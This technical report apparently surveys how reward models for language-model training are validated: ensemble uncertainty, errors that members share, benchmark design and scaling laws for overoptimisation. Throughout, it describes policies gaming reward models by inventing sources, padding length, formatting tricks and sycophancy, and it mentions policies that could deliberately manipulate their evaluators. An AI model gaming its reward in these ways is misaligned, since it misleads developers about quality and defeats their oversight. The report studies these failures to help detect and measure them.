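ECE was typically below 0.10 and EBCE typically below 0.04. The low EBCE is weak evidence that the intervals are good, since a model with an ECE of 0.08 and zero-width intervals would also have an EBCE of 0.04. For two of the general-purpose models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, every method had an EBCE below 0.01 after training on UltraFeedback, but wide intervals could also produce this. With the 32-billion-parameter model, EBCE rose sharply for the ensemble of heads, a failure that an average over all the configurations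 would hide. The researchers think it may be due to overfitting.

The study left out reinforcement learning because the choice of training algorithm would have made it harder to isolate the quality of the estimates. All the test responses existed before the experiment, so the results don't show whether uncertainty rises on the responses a policy produces when it is trained to score highly, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

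### Does disagreement track error?

Reward models in an ensemble do disagree. Banerjee and colleagues used their ten identically trained reward models to score the preferred responses in the four parts of RewardBench. The variance of the ten scores for each response ranged from 3 to 14, or standard deviations of 1.7 to 3.7. These are large differences, because under the Bradley–Terry model, raising one response's score by 2 turns an even split into an 88% preference.

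Some of this variance could come from the arbitrary constant in each model's scores. To check, the researchers also calculated the variance of the difference between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, where such constants cancel. This variance was substantial too, so the constants don't explain all of it. But the models may still have agreed about which response was better. For example, score differences of 1, 3 and 6 from three models have a high variance, but all favour the same response.

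The models were also less independent than their description suggests. The researchers trained one model with 2 billion parameters, attached nine more output layers, froze the rest of the network and trained only the ten layers, each on half of the data at a low learning rate. Part of the spread in scores may therefore be left over from random starting values. The experiment shows that a single reward model's scores depend heavily on chance, but it did not test whether the scores varied most where they were most wrong.

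An older experiment, reported in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022), did test this, with discouraging results. It built ensembles from a language model with 417 million parameters. Each member started with its own random output layer, and its whole network was trained on its own random half of the comparisons between summaries. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated. But when the researchers chose 4,096 pairs to label based on how much the members disagreed, the resulting model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen pairs.

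This might have happened because all the pairs were about equally informative, so they tested the uncertainty estimates directly:

1. They trained a reward model on all the human labels and treated its predicted preferences as the truth.
2. They drew artificial labels from those predictions, so they knew exactly how much of the variation was aleatoric.
3. They trained an ensemble on a subset of the pairs with these labels.
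4. For each pair they measured the ensemble's error, as the KL divergence between its predicted preference and the true one, and compared this with the members' disagreement.

The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, where 1 would indicate a perfect uncertainty estimate and 0 a useless one. If both quantities are roughly normal after rescaling, a correlation of 0.36 means that the more uncertain of two predictions is also the less accurate one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Using more ensemble members and larger models raised the correlation only modestly.

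Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. Their experiment used models that are small by today's standards and treated another reward model as the ground truth, so 0.36 is not a reliable figure for current systems. The experiment does show that an ensemble can be well calibrated and still give poor uncertainty estimates.

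### Mistakes that the whole ensemble shares

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues tested the suspicion about pretraining with their 25 reward models per task, built from five separately pretrained versions of T5. The models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out data. In a dialogue task, for example, the 3-billion-parameter models averaged 69.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning made the models' rankings diverge further, especially when the KL coefficient was low.

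Reward models with the same pretraining made some of the same mistakes. When one model picked a response, others from the same pretrained version scored it higher than models from different versions did. This gap remained when larger models were used. Ensembles of models with different pretraining gave better results than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single models.

Some errors still appeared in every ensemble member. Policies trained for factual summaries wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answer formats. In one case, every member gave a high score to a long reply that did not answer the question, so disagreement was too low to reveal the error.

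A simple formula explains why adding members doesn't solve this. Suppose each of K members has an error with variance σ², and the correlation between any two members' errors is ρ. If ρ is not negative, each error can be split into a shared part with variance ρσ² and an individual part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging leaves the shared part as it is and divides the variance of the individual part by K:

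variance of the average error = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K).

Disagreement depends only on the individual part, so its expected variance is (1 − ρ)σ². The table gives both as percentages of σ²:

| Correlation of errors | Error variance left with 5 members | With 10 members | With 100 members | Variance between members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 1% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 28% | 21% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 52% | 46% | 41% | 60% |
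| 0.8 | 84% | 82% | 80% | 20% |

When the errors of an ensemble's members have a correlation of 0.8, going from five members to a hundred removes only another 4% of a single member's error variance. Disagreement between members is also a misleading measure of the average's error. If each member's typical error is σ, the average of five members has a typical error of 0.92σ, but the standard deviation between members is only 0.45σ. With uncorrelated errors, these figures would be 0.45σ and σ, respectively. As the correlation rises, the average becomes less reliable while the members agree more.

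Recent measurements with language-model judges give error correlations below 0.8, but high enough to matter. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten open-weight judges on 1,133 RewardBench pairs and found an average error correlation of 0.206. K judges with an average error correlation of ρ are equivalent to K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent judges, so these ten were equivalent to about 3.5. On a dataset of safety judgements, they were equivalent to 2.9. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while different models averaged 0.24. At a correlation of 0.37, an ensemble of five seeds would be equivalent to about two independent judges. These correlations are between right-or-wrong verdicts, so they may not carry over exactly to errors in continuous scores.

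*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar loss, and also found that the best single judge did better than the panel's majority vote. Weaker judges that make the same mistakes can outvote a better judge without adding much information.

### What agreement can never reveal

ρ is the correlation between the reward models' errors, and calculating an error requires knowing the true quality. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the true quality can't be determined from the scores alone. Suppose five reward models all give a long answer a score of 3. They are all correct if its true quality on the same scale is 3, but each is off by 2 if its true quality is 1. The scores are the same in both cases, so any statistic calculated from them is too. Distinguishing the cases requires outside evidence or an extra assumption.

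An error that is the same for every response to a prompt does little harm, because it doesn't affect which response wins. The dangerous errors are those that all members share and that differ between responses, since a policy can raise its score by producing more of whatever the models overrate. Several causes produce such errors:

- Labellers had a common bias, such as preferring a thorough-looking answer with a mistake in it.
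- The shared base model doesn't represent a relevant difference, such as the one between a correct and an incorrect drug dose.
- Every member uses the same wrong assumption about how people choose.
- Filtering removed the same cases from every member's training data.

Pretraining the members separately can expose some errors of the second type. It does nothing about the labels, the assumption or the filter.

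Afrin and Shihab also show how far selection can amplify the errors that remain. In best-of-n sampling with an ensemble's average score, the expected amount by which the winning score overstates the response's quality is at most

b + √(2v · ln n).

Here b is the average error common to all responses to that prompt, and v is an upper bound on the variance of the ensemble's remaining error. With σ² = 1, a correlation of 0.8 between members and 16 responses, the second term is 2.16 for five members and 2.11 for a hundred. With five uncorrelated members it would be 1.05. The expected loss of true quality, compared with the best of the 16, is at most twice the second term.

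These are upper limits, and actual errors may be much smaller. They also rest on the strong assumptions that the members' scores are on a common scale and that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution with the stated variance. A version of the result allows the search to adapt to earlier scores, but only if the limit on the errors still holds each time it adapts. It doesn't cover ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the policy keeps changing and can start producing responses where the limit fails.

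A version with weaker assumptions about the distribution of errors was valid but useless in practice when the researchers tried it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. The estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but because the estimate came from only 80 pairs of responses, the method had to add a safety margin of about 0.61. This made every guarantee as wide as the scale. The researchers calculate that a useful guarantee would require about 100,000 pairs.

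Averaging the scores of five reward models still helped somewhat. In a test on 120 problems with 32 candidate answers each, the averaged scores selected a correct answer 10% of the time, about 3 percentage points more often than single models did on average. But about 37% of the problems had at least one correct candidate, so the ensemble chose a wrong answer for most of the problems that had one. More elaborate ways of combining the scores, including penalties for disagreement between the models, did not reliably select better answers than the plain average. The policy was very small and solved few problems, so these percentages may not apply to stronger policies.

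### Checking against evidence from outside

Developers can't detect a shared error from the models' scores alone, so they need ratings whose mistakes have a different source, such as ratings from experts with time to check facts. Subtracting an expert's rating from each model's score gives an estimate of that model's error, but every estimate then includes the expert's own mistakes, so the models appear to share more error than they do. If their shared error has a variance of 0.5 and the expert's ratings have independent noise with a variance of 0.25, the apparent shared variance is 0.75.

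The developer can correct this by using two experts who work independently. The developer measures the models' errors against each expert separately, then calculates the covariance between the two sets of estimates. The experts' separate mistakes cancel on average, which leaves a covariance of 0.5. The correction fails if both experts make the same mistake.

Two other reward models make a much weaker outside check. Afrin and Shihab compared two from different families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, where no program can check the answer, the two models tended to rank responses in opposite orders, so at least one was a poor measure of quality.

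A reward model record that gives only an average ECE leaves a reader unable to judge the uncertainty estimates. It should also give:

- **Calibration by group.** ECE and the number of pairs for each topic, language and source of responses, so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel.
- **Confident mistakes.** The confident-right and confident-wrong counts, with the interval widths and the multiplier c behind them. Counts matter because zero confident mistakes in 100 pairs is still consistent with a true rate of about 3%.
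- **Tracking.** The rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and error against trusted ratings, with the way the developers measured that error.
- **What the members share.** The base model, preference data, labellers and filters that all members have in common, since these are possible sources of shared error.
- **Correlation of errors.** Its estimated value, who or what supplied the outside ratings, and whether the estimate corrects for noise in them.
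- **The responses tested.** Whether they came from the reference policy, from other models or from a policy already optimised against this reward model.

Developers who already have a held-out set can count confident mistakes without collecting new labels. Measuring the correlation of errors takes more work, because each response needs at least two independent trusted ratings. Developers who can't collect those ratings for the whole test set could collect them for responses on which all the members agree and the score is unusually high. This sample would give a biased estimate of the correlation, but it would focus the experts' time on responses where a shared mistake would do the most damage and would not show up as disagreement.

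## What does a good validation score show, and what does it leave out?

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its held-out accuracy, which is its accuracy on preference pairs they kept out of training. This check is simpler than any test of the model's uncertainty.

Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, only their order, so a model that separates every pair by 0.01 can do as well as one that separates them by 10. The result also depends on which pairs are in the test. If developers hold back a random tenth of their own data, the test pairs have the same labellers, prompts and response models as the training pairs, and a reward model that has learned the labellers' mistakes is marked correct when it repeats them. Public benchmarks use pairs from other sources, but their labels also contain errors.

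### How benchmark items are built

The first widely used benchmark was *RewardBench* (2024), the source of the test pairs in *RewardUQ*. Some items pair working code with a version that has a bug, and others pair a proper refusal with a harmful answer. By early 2025 the best reward models scored 95% or higher, which made them hard to tell apart.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test of 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them from unreleased conversations between users and chatbots. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones. The table shows how the researchers decided which response was right and gives the scores of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model in their results.

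| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response right | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree that it is accurate | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program confirms that it obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | It matches the majority answer of several models, and a person has checked it | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | It refuses where a rubric calls for refusal, and a person has checked it | 96.7 |
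| Focus | 495 | It answers the actual prompt, not a slightly altered one | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers, such as any colour of the rainbow | 81.2 |

The Ties score measures whether every correct answer scores above every wrong one, and whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. If the correct answers "red" and "green" score 2.0 and 1.8 and a wrong answer scores 0.5, the gap is 1.3 and the spread is 0.2, so the model passes.

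The top model averaged 84.1, but averages can mislead a developer with a particular use in mind. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, averaged only 79.5 but scored 89.8 on maths. These results date from 2025 and don't include newer general-purpose models.

Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The format may explain part of the drop, because models must pick the right response from four instead of two, which lowers the score from guessing from 50% to 25%. If a model ranks the right response above any one wrong response 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will rank the right response above all three wrong ones only 73% of the time.

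The labels also have limits. For factuality, Malik and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the responses, then discarded the roughly 30% of items where Claude Sonnet 3.7 disagreed with GPT-4o. Like the filtering of human labels, this removes hard cases along with mistakes.

Newer benchmarks cover single domains. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on long research reports like those that Lv and colleagues' labellers compared. AI judges scored the reports against rubrics, and people who had or were studying for doctorates removed items where they completely disagreed with the result. The benchmark has 160 pairs, 138 sets of three and 33 sets of four. On the pairs, the Skywork model that led RewardBench 2 was right 68.1% of the time, compared with 91.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so the Skywork model's success on chat responses had not carried over to reports.

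The judges' ranking also changed with the format. GPT-4.1 was best on pairs but picked the best of three reports only 60.1% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 91.3% of the time and came first overall. Its lead warrants some caution because Gemini 2.5 Pro produced some of the labels, and models from one family may favor similar outputs.

### Does a higher score give a better policy?

Malik and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores predict how well a reward model performs in two uses. For best-of-n sampling, they generated 16 responses per prompt with an open 8-billion-parameter policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, and had each of 113 reward models pick one. Benchmark scores predicted the quality of the picks well, with a correlation of 0.87 across the reward models. The researchers deliberately used a fairly weak policy, because stronger ones often gave too many correct responses for the choice to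 matter. The correlation may therefore be lower for a strong policy on easy tasks.

The same policy was trained against 17 reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on a set of nine tasks. The table shows five of the results. The two policy columns use different tasks, so scores can be compared only within a column.

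| Reward model's base and training data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same base as the policy, Tulu and Skywork data | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Same base, Tulu data, poor training settings | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Same base, labels deliberately reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Same base, Skywork data only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 8B Instruct, Tulu and Skywork data | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

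A very low score predicted a bad policy. But above about 50, a higher score made little difference to the policy if the reward model shared the policy's base and had been trained on similar prompts. Nine such reward models had scores from 49.8 to 68.7, and their policies all ended between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the highest score in the experiment barely improved the policy.

Malik and colleagues attribute that failure to a mismatch between the reward model's base and the policy. Llama 8B Instruct and the Tulu policy descend from the same pretrained model, but their later training differs. Only three of the 17 reward models had a different base, and all three were used to train the same policy, so the experiment can't show how general the effect is. Each PPO score also comes from the best checkpoint across several settings, which inflates the scores. Still, the same pattern appeared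 on other benchmarks. The researchers advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

Earlier evidence suggested that the link between validation scores and results after training was weak. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top models of the time, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results.

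### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why accuracy matters less in reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling simply picks the highest-scoring response, so a reward model that ranks every response correctly is always the best choice. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the differences between scores, because it raises the probability of a response according to how far its score is above average. If the responses a policy produces all get nearly the same score, the policy hardly changes.

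Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores over responses drawn from the policy. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

Suppose a policy gives three responses equally often. One reward model scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51, and another scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. Both rank the responses the same way, but the second model's scores have 2,500 times the variance, so the minimum training time is about 14 times longer with the first. Rescaling the scores would fix the problem here, but it would not help with a reward model that gives widely different scores only to responses the policy almost never writes.

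A reward model with low ranking accuracy can still train a policy well. For example, a reward model might give the best of 1,000 possible responses a very high score but rank the other 999 in exactly the wrong order. It would rank only 0.2% of all pairs correctly, yet it could quickly train a policy to give the best response, provided the policy already produces that response occasionally. The proof assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every response.

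To test the theory on language models, the researchers treated an existing reward model as the true reward and trained other reward models on labels derived from it. They put all the scores on a common scale. The policy had 2.8 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on other models' responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own responses | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
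| Trained half on each kind | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| Trained on other models' responses | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| Perfect ranking, scores pushed closer together | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

Training with a reward model that ranked outputs perfectly raised true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, training with a learned reward model raised true reward more than training on the true reward directly. The advantage didn't last, because true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and could then fall. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. These results come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to demonstrate the effect, so they don't show that accuracy is generally unhelpful.

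The table also shows how a benchmark can lead developers to choose the wrong reward model. A benchmark made of other models' responses would rank the reward model in the third row (76.2%) above the one in the first (63.0%), but the order is reversed on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues found that reward models accurate only on other models' responses were poor for training. When they were used, the policy's score tended to rise without the policy improving. In another experiment with four public reward models, the best choice varied from policy to policy.

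### A small average error can hide a large one

Even a test on the policy's own responses can miss an error that later dominates. Suppose the reference policy gives three kinds of answer to a prompt:

| Answer | Share of answers | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Vague | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Confident, with an invented source | 0.1% | −1 | 2 |

The reward model is wrong only about the third answer. Its average error is 0.003, and it ranks 99.6% of pairs of different answers correctly. But a policy that maximises the score without a KL penalty will always invent a source. The penalty helps only if it is strong enough. With the KL coefficient β at 1, the optimal policy gives the correct answer 73% of the time, and average true quality rises from 0.50 to 0.72. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy invents a source 98% of the time, and average true quality drops to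 −0.96. Best-of-16 sampling would do little harm, because only 1.6% of batches would contain an invented source.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward model's low average error on test data does not by itself guarantee a good policy. They consider a policy optimised against a reward model whose average error on a fixed test distribution is at most ε, and measure the policy's regret, which is how far its true performance falls short of the best possible. If the fixed distribution covers everything the policy could do, a small enough ε guarantees low regret. But for any given ε above zero, there are distributions on which a reward model can meet that limit and still produce a policy with high regret. Penalising the policy for moving away from a reference policy does not remove the problem in general.

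If the average error on the test data is ε, a response that makes up a share p of that data can have an error as large as ε/p. In the example, this limit is 0.003/0.001, or 3, which is exactly the error on the invented source. Guaranteeing that this error is at most 0.1 would require an average error of 0.0001 or less. Any particular long response from a language model has a probability far below one in a thousand, so no realistic accuracy target can guarantee a small error on that response.

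This worst-case theorem shows that a policy can be bad even when the reward model's average error is low, but not how often this happens. Reward models also tend to treat similar responses alike, so testing one on some responses with invented sources provides evidence about how it scores others. Developers can therefore add rare but harmful kinds of response to the test set and report those results separately, since an average over typical responses would hide them.

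### Same meaning, different wording

A reward model can also get benchmark items right for the wrong reason. In every maths item of the original RewardBench, the correct response put its final answer in a typeset box, while the incorrect one put it under a heading. A rule that always picked the boxed answer would have scored 100% on these items. When *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%.

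One study tested ten reward models on RewardBench items that had been changed in 28 ways. Some changes added quotation marks or extra spaces, some paraphrased the text or introduced typing errors, and others were specific to code, maths or safety. None of the changes should affect which response is better, so a sound reward model should keep its ranking. All ten models lost accuracy, and sometimes did worse than guessing. The scalar model that was most accurate on the original items lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

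Some of the changes don't resemble ordinary use. In one, the researchers added the comment "bad" to each line of correct code and "good" to each line of faulty code. Few users would do this, but a policy in training could produce something similar by chance and learn to repeat it. Automatic paraphrases can also alter the meaning slightly, so a small loss of accuracy on those isn't always due to a flaw in the reward model.

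Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same response. On ordinary chat items its accuracy was 90.5%, compared with 93.6% for a model trained in the usual way, so a developer who looked only at the original benchmark would have picked the usual model. On the altered items, the model trained on paraphrases was more accurate, at 82.6% compared with 78.3%. When the researchers used the two models to select responses, an AI judge preferred those selected by the paraphrase-trained model in up to 59% of comparisons.

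RM-Bench, another benchmark, tests sensitivity to style by varying style separately from correctness. In its hard items, the wrong response has the more attractive style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists an older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters at 88.9% on easy items and 42.1% on hard ones, which is worse than guessing. The newer 8-billion-parameter model that led RewardBench 2 scores 97.0% and 86.5%. Reward models have become less sensitive to the kinds of style this benchmark covers.

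### Searching for biases nobody listed

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five high-quality reward models and still found biases related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts). They also found that the reward models favoured the styles of particular language models and were sensitive to the order of answers.

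Accuracy is a poor guide to how much bias a model still has. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured accuracy on unaltered items and susceptibility to a range of biases. Two of the newer Skywork models had accuracies of 80.3% and 83.0%, but the same average bias rate, 11.4%.

Tests like these only find biases that someone thought to look for. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) instead uses a language model to propose possible biases and refine them over several rounds. The search found that one of the leading open Skywork models often wrongly favoured responses with redundant spacing or made-up content. To check how much the method misses, the researchers planted biases and tested whether it found them. This is a useful control, although planted biases may be easier to find than natural ones.

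*RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from explanations of individual scores. From 50 pairs of responses scored by one older reward model, it identified six features that a policy might exploit. It then used features found this way to build corrective training data for three reward models, all of which improved on two bias benchmarks and largely kept their general accuracy. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) use the reward model itself to guide the search for responses it misjudges, so they don't need a list of suspected biases.

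An automated search that finds no biases is weak evidence that a reward model is unbiased. The result depends on the prompts, the model proposing possible biases, and how long the search ran, so a record should include all three along with any biases found.

### When the test overlaps with the training data

A benchmark score is inflated if some of the test pairs were in the reward model's training data. Suppose a model's accuracy on new pairs is 75%, but it has memorised 10% of the test pairs. Its measured accuracy will be 77.5%, and that 2.5-point difference is larger than many of the gains developers report.

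Training data can overlap with a benchmark even without exact copies. The same prompt may appear with different responses, or developers may choose training data because it raises a benchmark score. Malik and colleagues describe the Skywork preference data as about 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets to produce reward models that do very well on existing benchmarks. They also found that scores on the old and new RewardBench agreed less closely for other developers' models than for their own, and they suggest that some developers may have tuned their models to the old one. This evidence is indirect because the two groups of models differ in other ways.

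In their own experiments, the choice of training data strongly affected the scores. With the same base model, training on Skywork data instead of Tulu data raised the Focus score from 71.3 to 93.7 and lowered the Factuality score from 74.3 to 62.9. The average rose by only 3.2 points. These results don't show that the Skywork data contained test items, but the average would have misled a developer who needed factual accuracy.

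If a reward model benchmark borrows prompts from the tests later used on the policy, the two results will agree partly because they share questions. Malik and colleagues therefore made sure that no prompts in RewardBench 2 overlapped with twenty widely used evaluations. This does not protect against training on RewardBench 2 itself now that it is public.

Models near the top of a leaderboard may not be independent successes. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) notes that a 70-billion-parameter reward model with a very high RewardBench score gets some of its training data from the same sources as a Skywork model. A record should include the exact version of each training dataset, the date of the benchmark and the method used to look for overlap. It should also specify whether the search covered paraphrases, since searching for identical text will miss them.

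### How to state a result

"68% accurate" tells a reader very little. For the Skywork model's result on pairs of research reports, a fuller statement would include the following:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompts | Research tasks in fields such as finance and technology, taken from two existing benchmarks |
| Response sources | Research agents and language models with web search, from 19 families across the whole benchmark |
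| Lengths | Mostly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, with lengths in each set within 10% of each other |
| Labels | AI judges using rubrics, followed by a human check |
| Result | 109 of 160 pairs correct |

The lengths matter because Liu, Zhong and colleagues matched them on purpose. This stops a reward model from scoring well just by preferring longer reports, but the result also can't show whether the model has that bias. Each language needs its own count and score, because if 150 of 160 pairs were in English, the other ten would barely affect the overall accuracy.

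The confidence interval shows how much the result could vary with a different sample of similar pairs. For a share p of n independent pairs, an approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

Here p is 109/160, or 0.681, and the square root is 0.037, so the interval is 0.681 ± 0.072, or about 61% to 75%. Narrowing it to ±3 percentage points would take about 930 pairs. The formula works badly for small samples and for shares close to 0% or 100%, where a Wilson interval is better. The same model picked the best report in 22 of the 33 sets of four reports, which gives a Wilson interval of about 50% to 80%.

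The formula gives too narrow an interval if several pairs share a prompt. Developers can instead resample whole prompts many times and measure how much the accuracy varies. Neither method accounts for wrong labels or for prompts unlike those in the test.

Comparing two reward models on the same items requires counting the items that only one of them gets right. The 70-billion-parameter model that Malik and colleagues trained got 106 of the 160 pairs right, three fewer than the Skywork model, a difference of 1.9 percentage points. If the Skywork model alone was right on 17 pairs and the larger model alone on 14, the 95% interval would extend about 6.8 points either side of that difference, and the test would give no good reason to prefer either model.

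## How much optimisation can a reward model withstand before its validation lapses?

A reward model's test results apply to responses like those tested. Optimisation shifts the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly, so results that held for the reference policy may not hold for the trained policy. The model's validated range therefore has to specify how much optimisation developers have checked, as well as which prompts and response sources.

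Some of the loss occurs even on familiar responses. Suppose a score is true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed, and the error makes up a quarter of the variance. High scorers then tend to have positive errors, and on average only three quarters of any rise in the score is a rise in quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that this effect shrinks the true gain but can't turn it into a loss. They attribute falls in quality mainly to the reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to reward length. The policy then writes answers longer than any in the data, and the score keeps rising after the extra length has stopped helping.

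### The rise and fall of true quality

Measuring this with people would take a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, used a reward model in their place:

1. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they call the gold reward model, compared 100,000 pairs of responses and always chose the one it scored higher.
2. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels.
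3. They optimised policies against the smaller models, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning.
4. The gold reward model scored the results.

The gold score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and the reference policy's average gold score set to zero, the fitted curves are

gold score = d(a − b · d) for best-of-n sampling,

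gold score = d(a − b · ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and take different values in the two formulas.

For best-of-n sampling, the usual formula for the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. With 16 samples this is 2.7726 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats, so d is about 1.35. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). The table uses invented constants, with a = 1 and two values of b:

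| Samples per prompt | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score if b = 0.2 | Gold score if b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 128 | 3.86 | 1.96 | 1.19 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 0.07 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

Doubling b moves the peak from about 1,400 samples to about 12. The small reward model's own score keeps rising in both cases, so a developer who watches only that score can't tell which case applies.

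The curve is flat near its peak, so stopping a little early loses little of the gain. For any values of a and b, stopping at half the peak's d, which is a quarter of its KL divergence, gives 75% of the maximum gain.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), which is even more sensitive to b. With a = 1, raising b from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the KL divergence at the peak from 20 nats to 7.4. A developer therefore can't rely on a limit that was safe for someone else's reward model.

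The best-of-n formula is well supported within this experiment. The researchers chose it using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller b and so withstood more optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Raising the KL coefficient did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It only had the same effect as stopping training earlier, though the researchers warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

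The experiment treats the gold reward model's scores as the truth, so it leaves out labellers' mistakes. Gao and colleagues also caution against extrapolating the curves to policies capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, which the policies they tested were not.

### What later experiments confirmed and revised

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, which train no separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgements to measure true quality, and the curve had half the error of a quadratic fit. Correcting for length did not remove the decline in quality. In 2025 experiments by Razin and colleagues, which used a reward model to measure true reward, that reward also levelled off and could then fall.

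The 2022 study had no clean rule for how the number of preference pairs affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that, in a simplified model, the gain in true quality is at most

σ · √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. While K is the smaller term, more optimisation can help. Once K passes the logarithm, the labels contain too little information to support any further gain.

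More labels raise this limit slowly. If 2pM grows from 1,000 to 10,000, the useful KL divergence grows by only 2.3 nats, from 6.9 to 9.2, and the largest possible gain rises from 3.7 to 4.3 standard deviations. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the formula can't give the limit's actual value, but it does show that ten times as many labels justify only a small increase in optimisation.

In this model, if the reward model gave the best estimate of quality that the labels allow, its average score would match average true quality even after optimisation, and true quality would level off without falling. True quality therefore fell in the experiments because the reward models made worse use of their labels than that.

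To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then tried best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest gold score for each reward model. For the smallest model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%.

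The evidence for strongly diminishing returns is good, but the exact formula is less certain. Plain log M explained 99.0% for the same model and fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. The square-root form had a clear statistical advantage only for the two larger models with noiseless labels. The experiment kept 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more varied prompts rather than more labels.

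The 2022 finding that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than guessing may not hold generally. The 2026 fit starts at 600 comparisons and matches the data closely enough to make such a threshold unlikely for the newer models, perhaps because they had better pretraining.

The 2026 experiment used no human labels and no policy training. The researchers used best-of-n sampling and also simulated the ideal KL-penalised policy by reweighting responses from the reference policy. A trained policy can learn to write responses that would hardly ever appear in the reference policy's samples.

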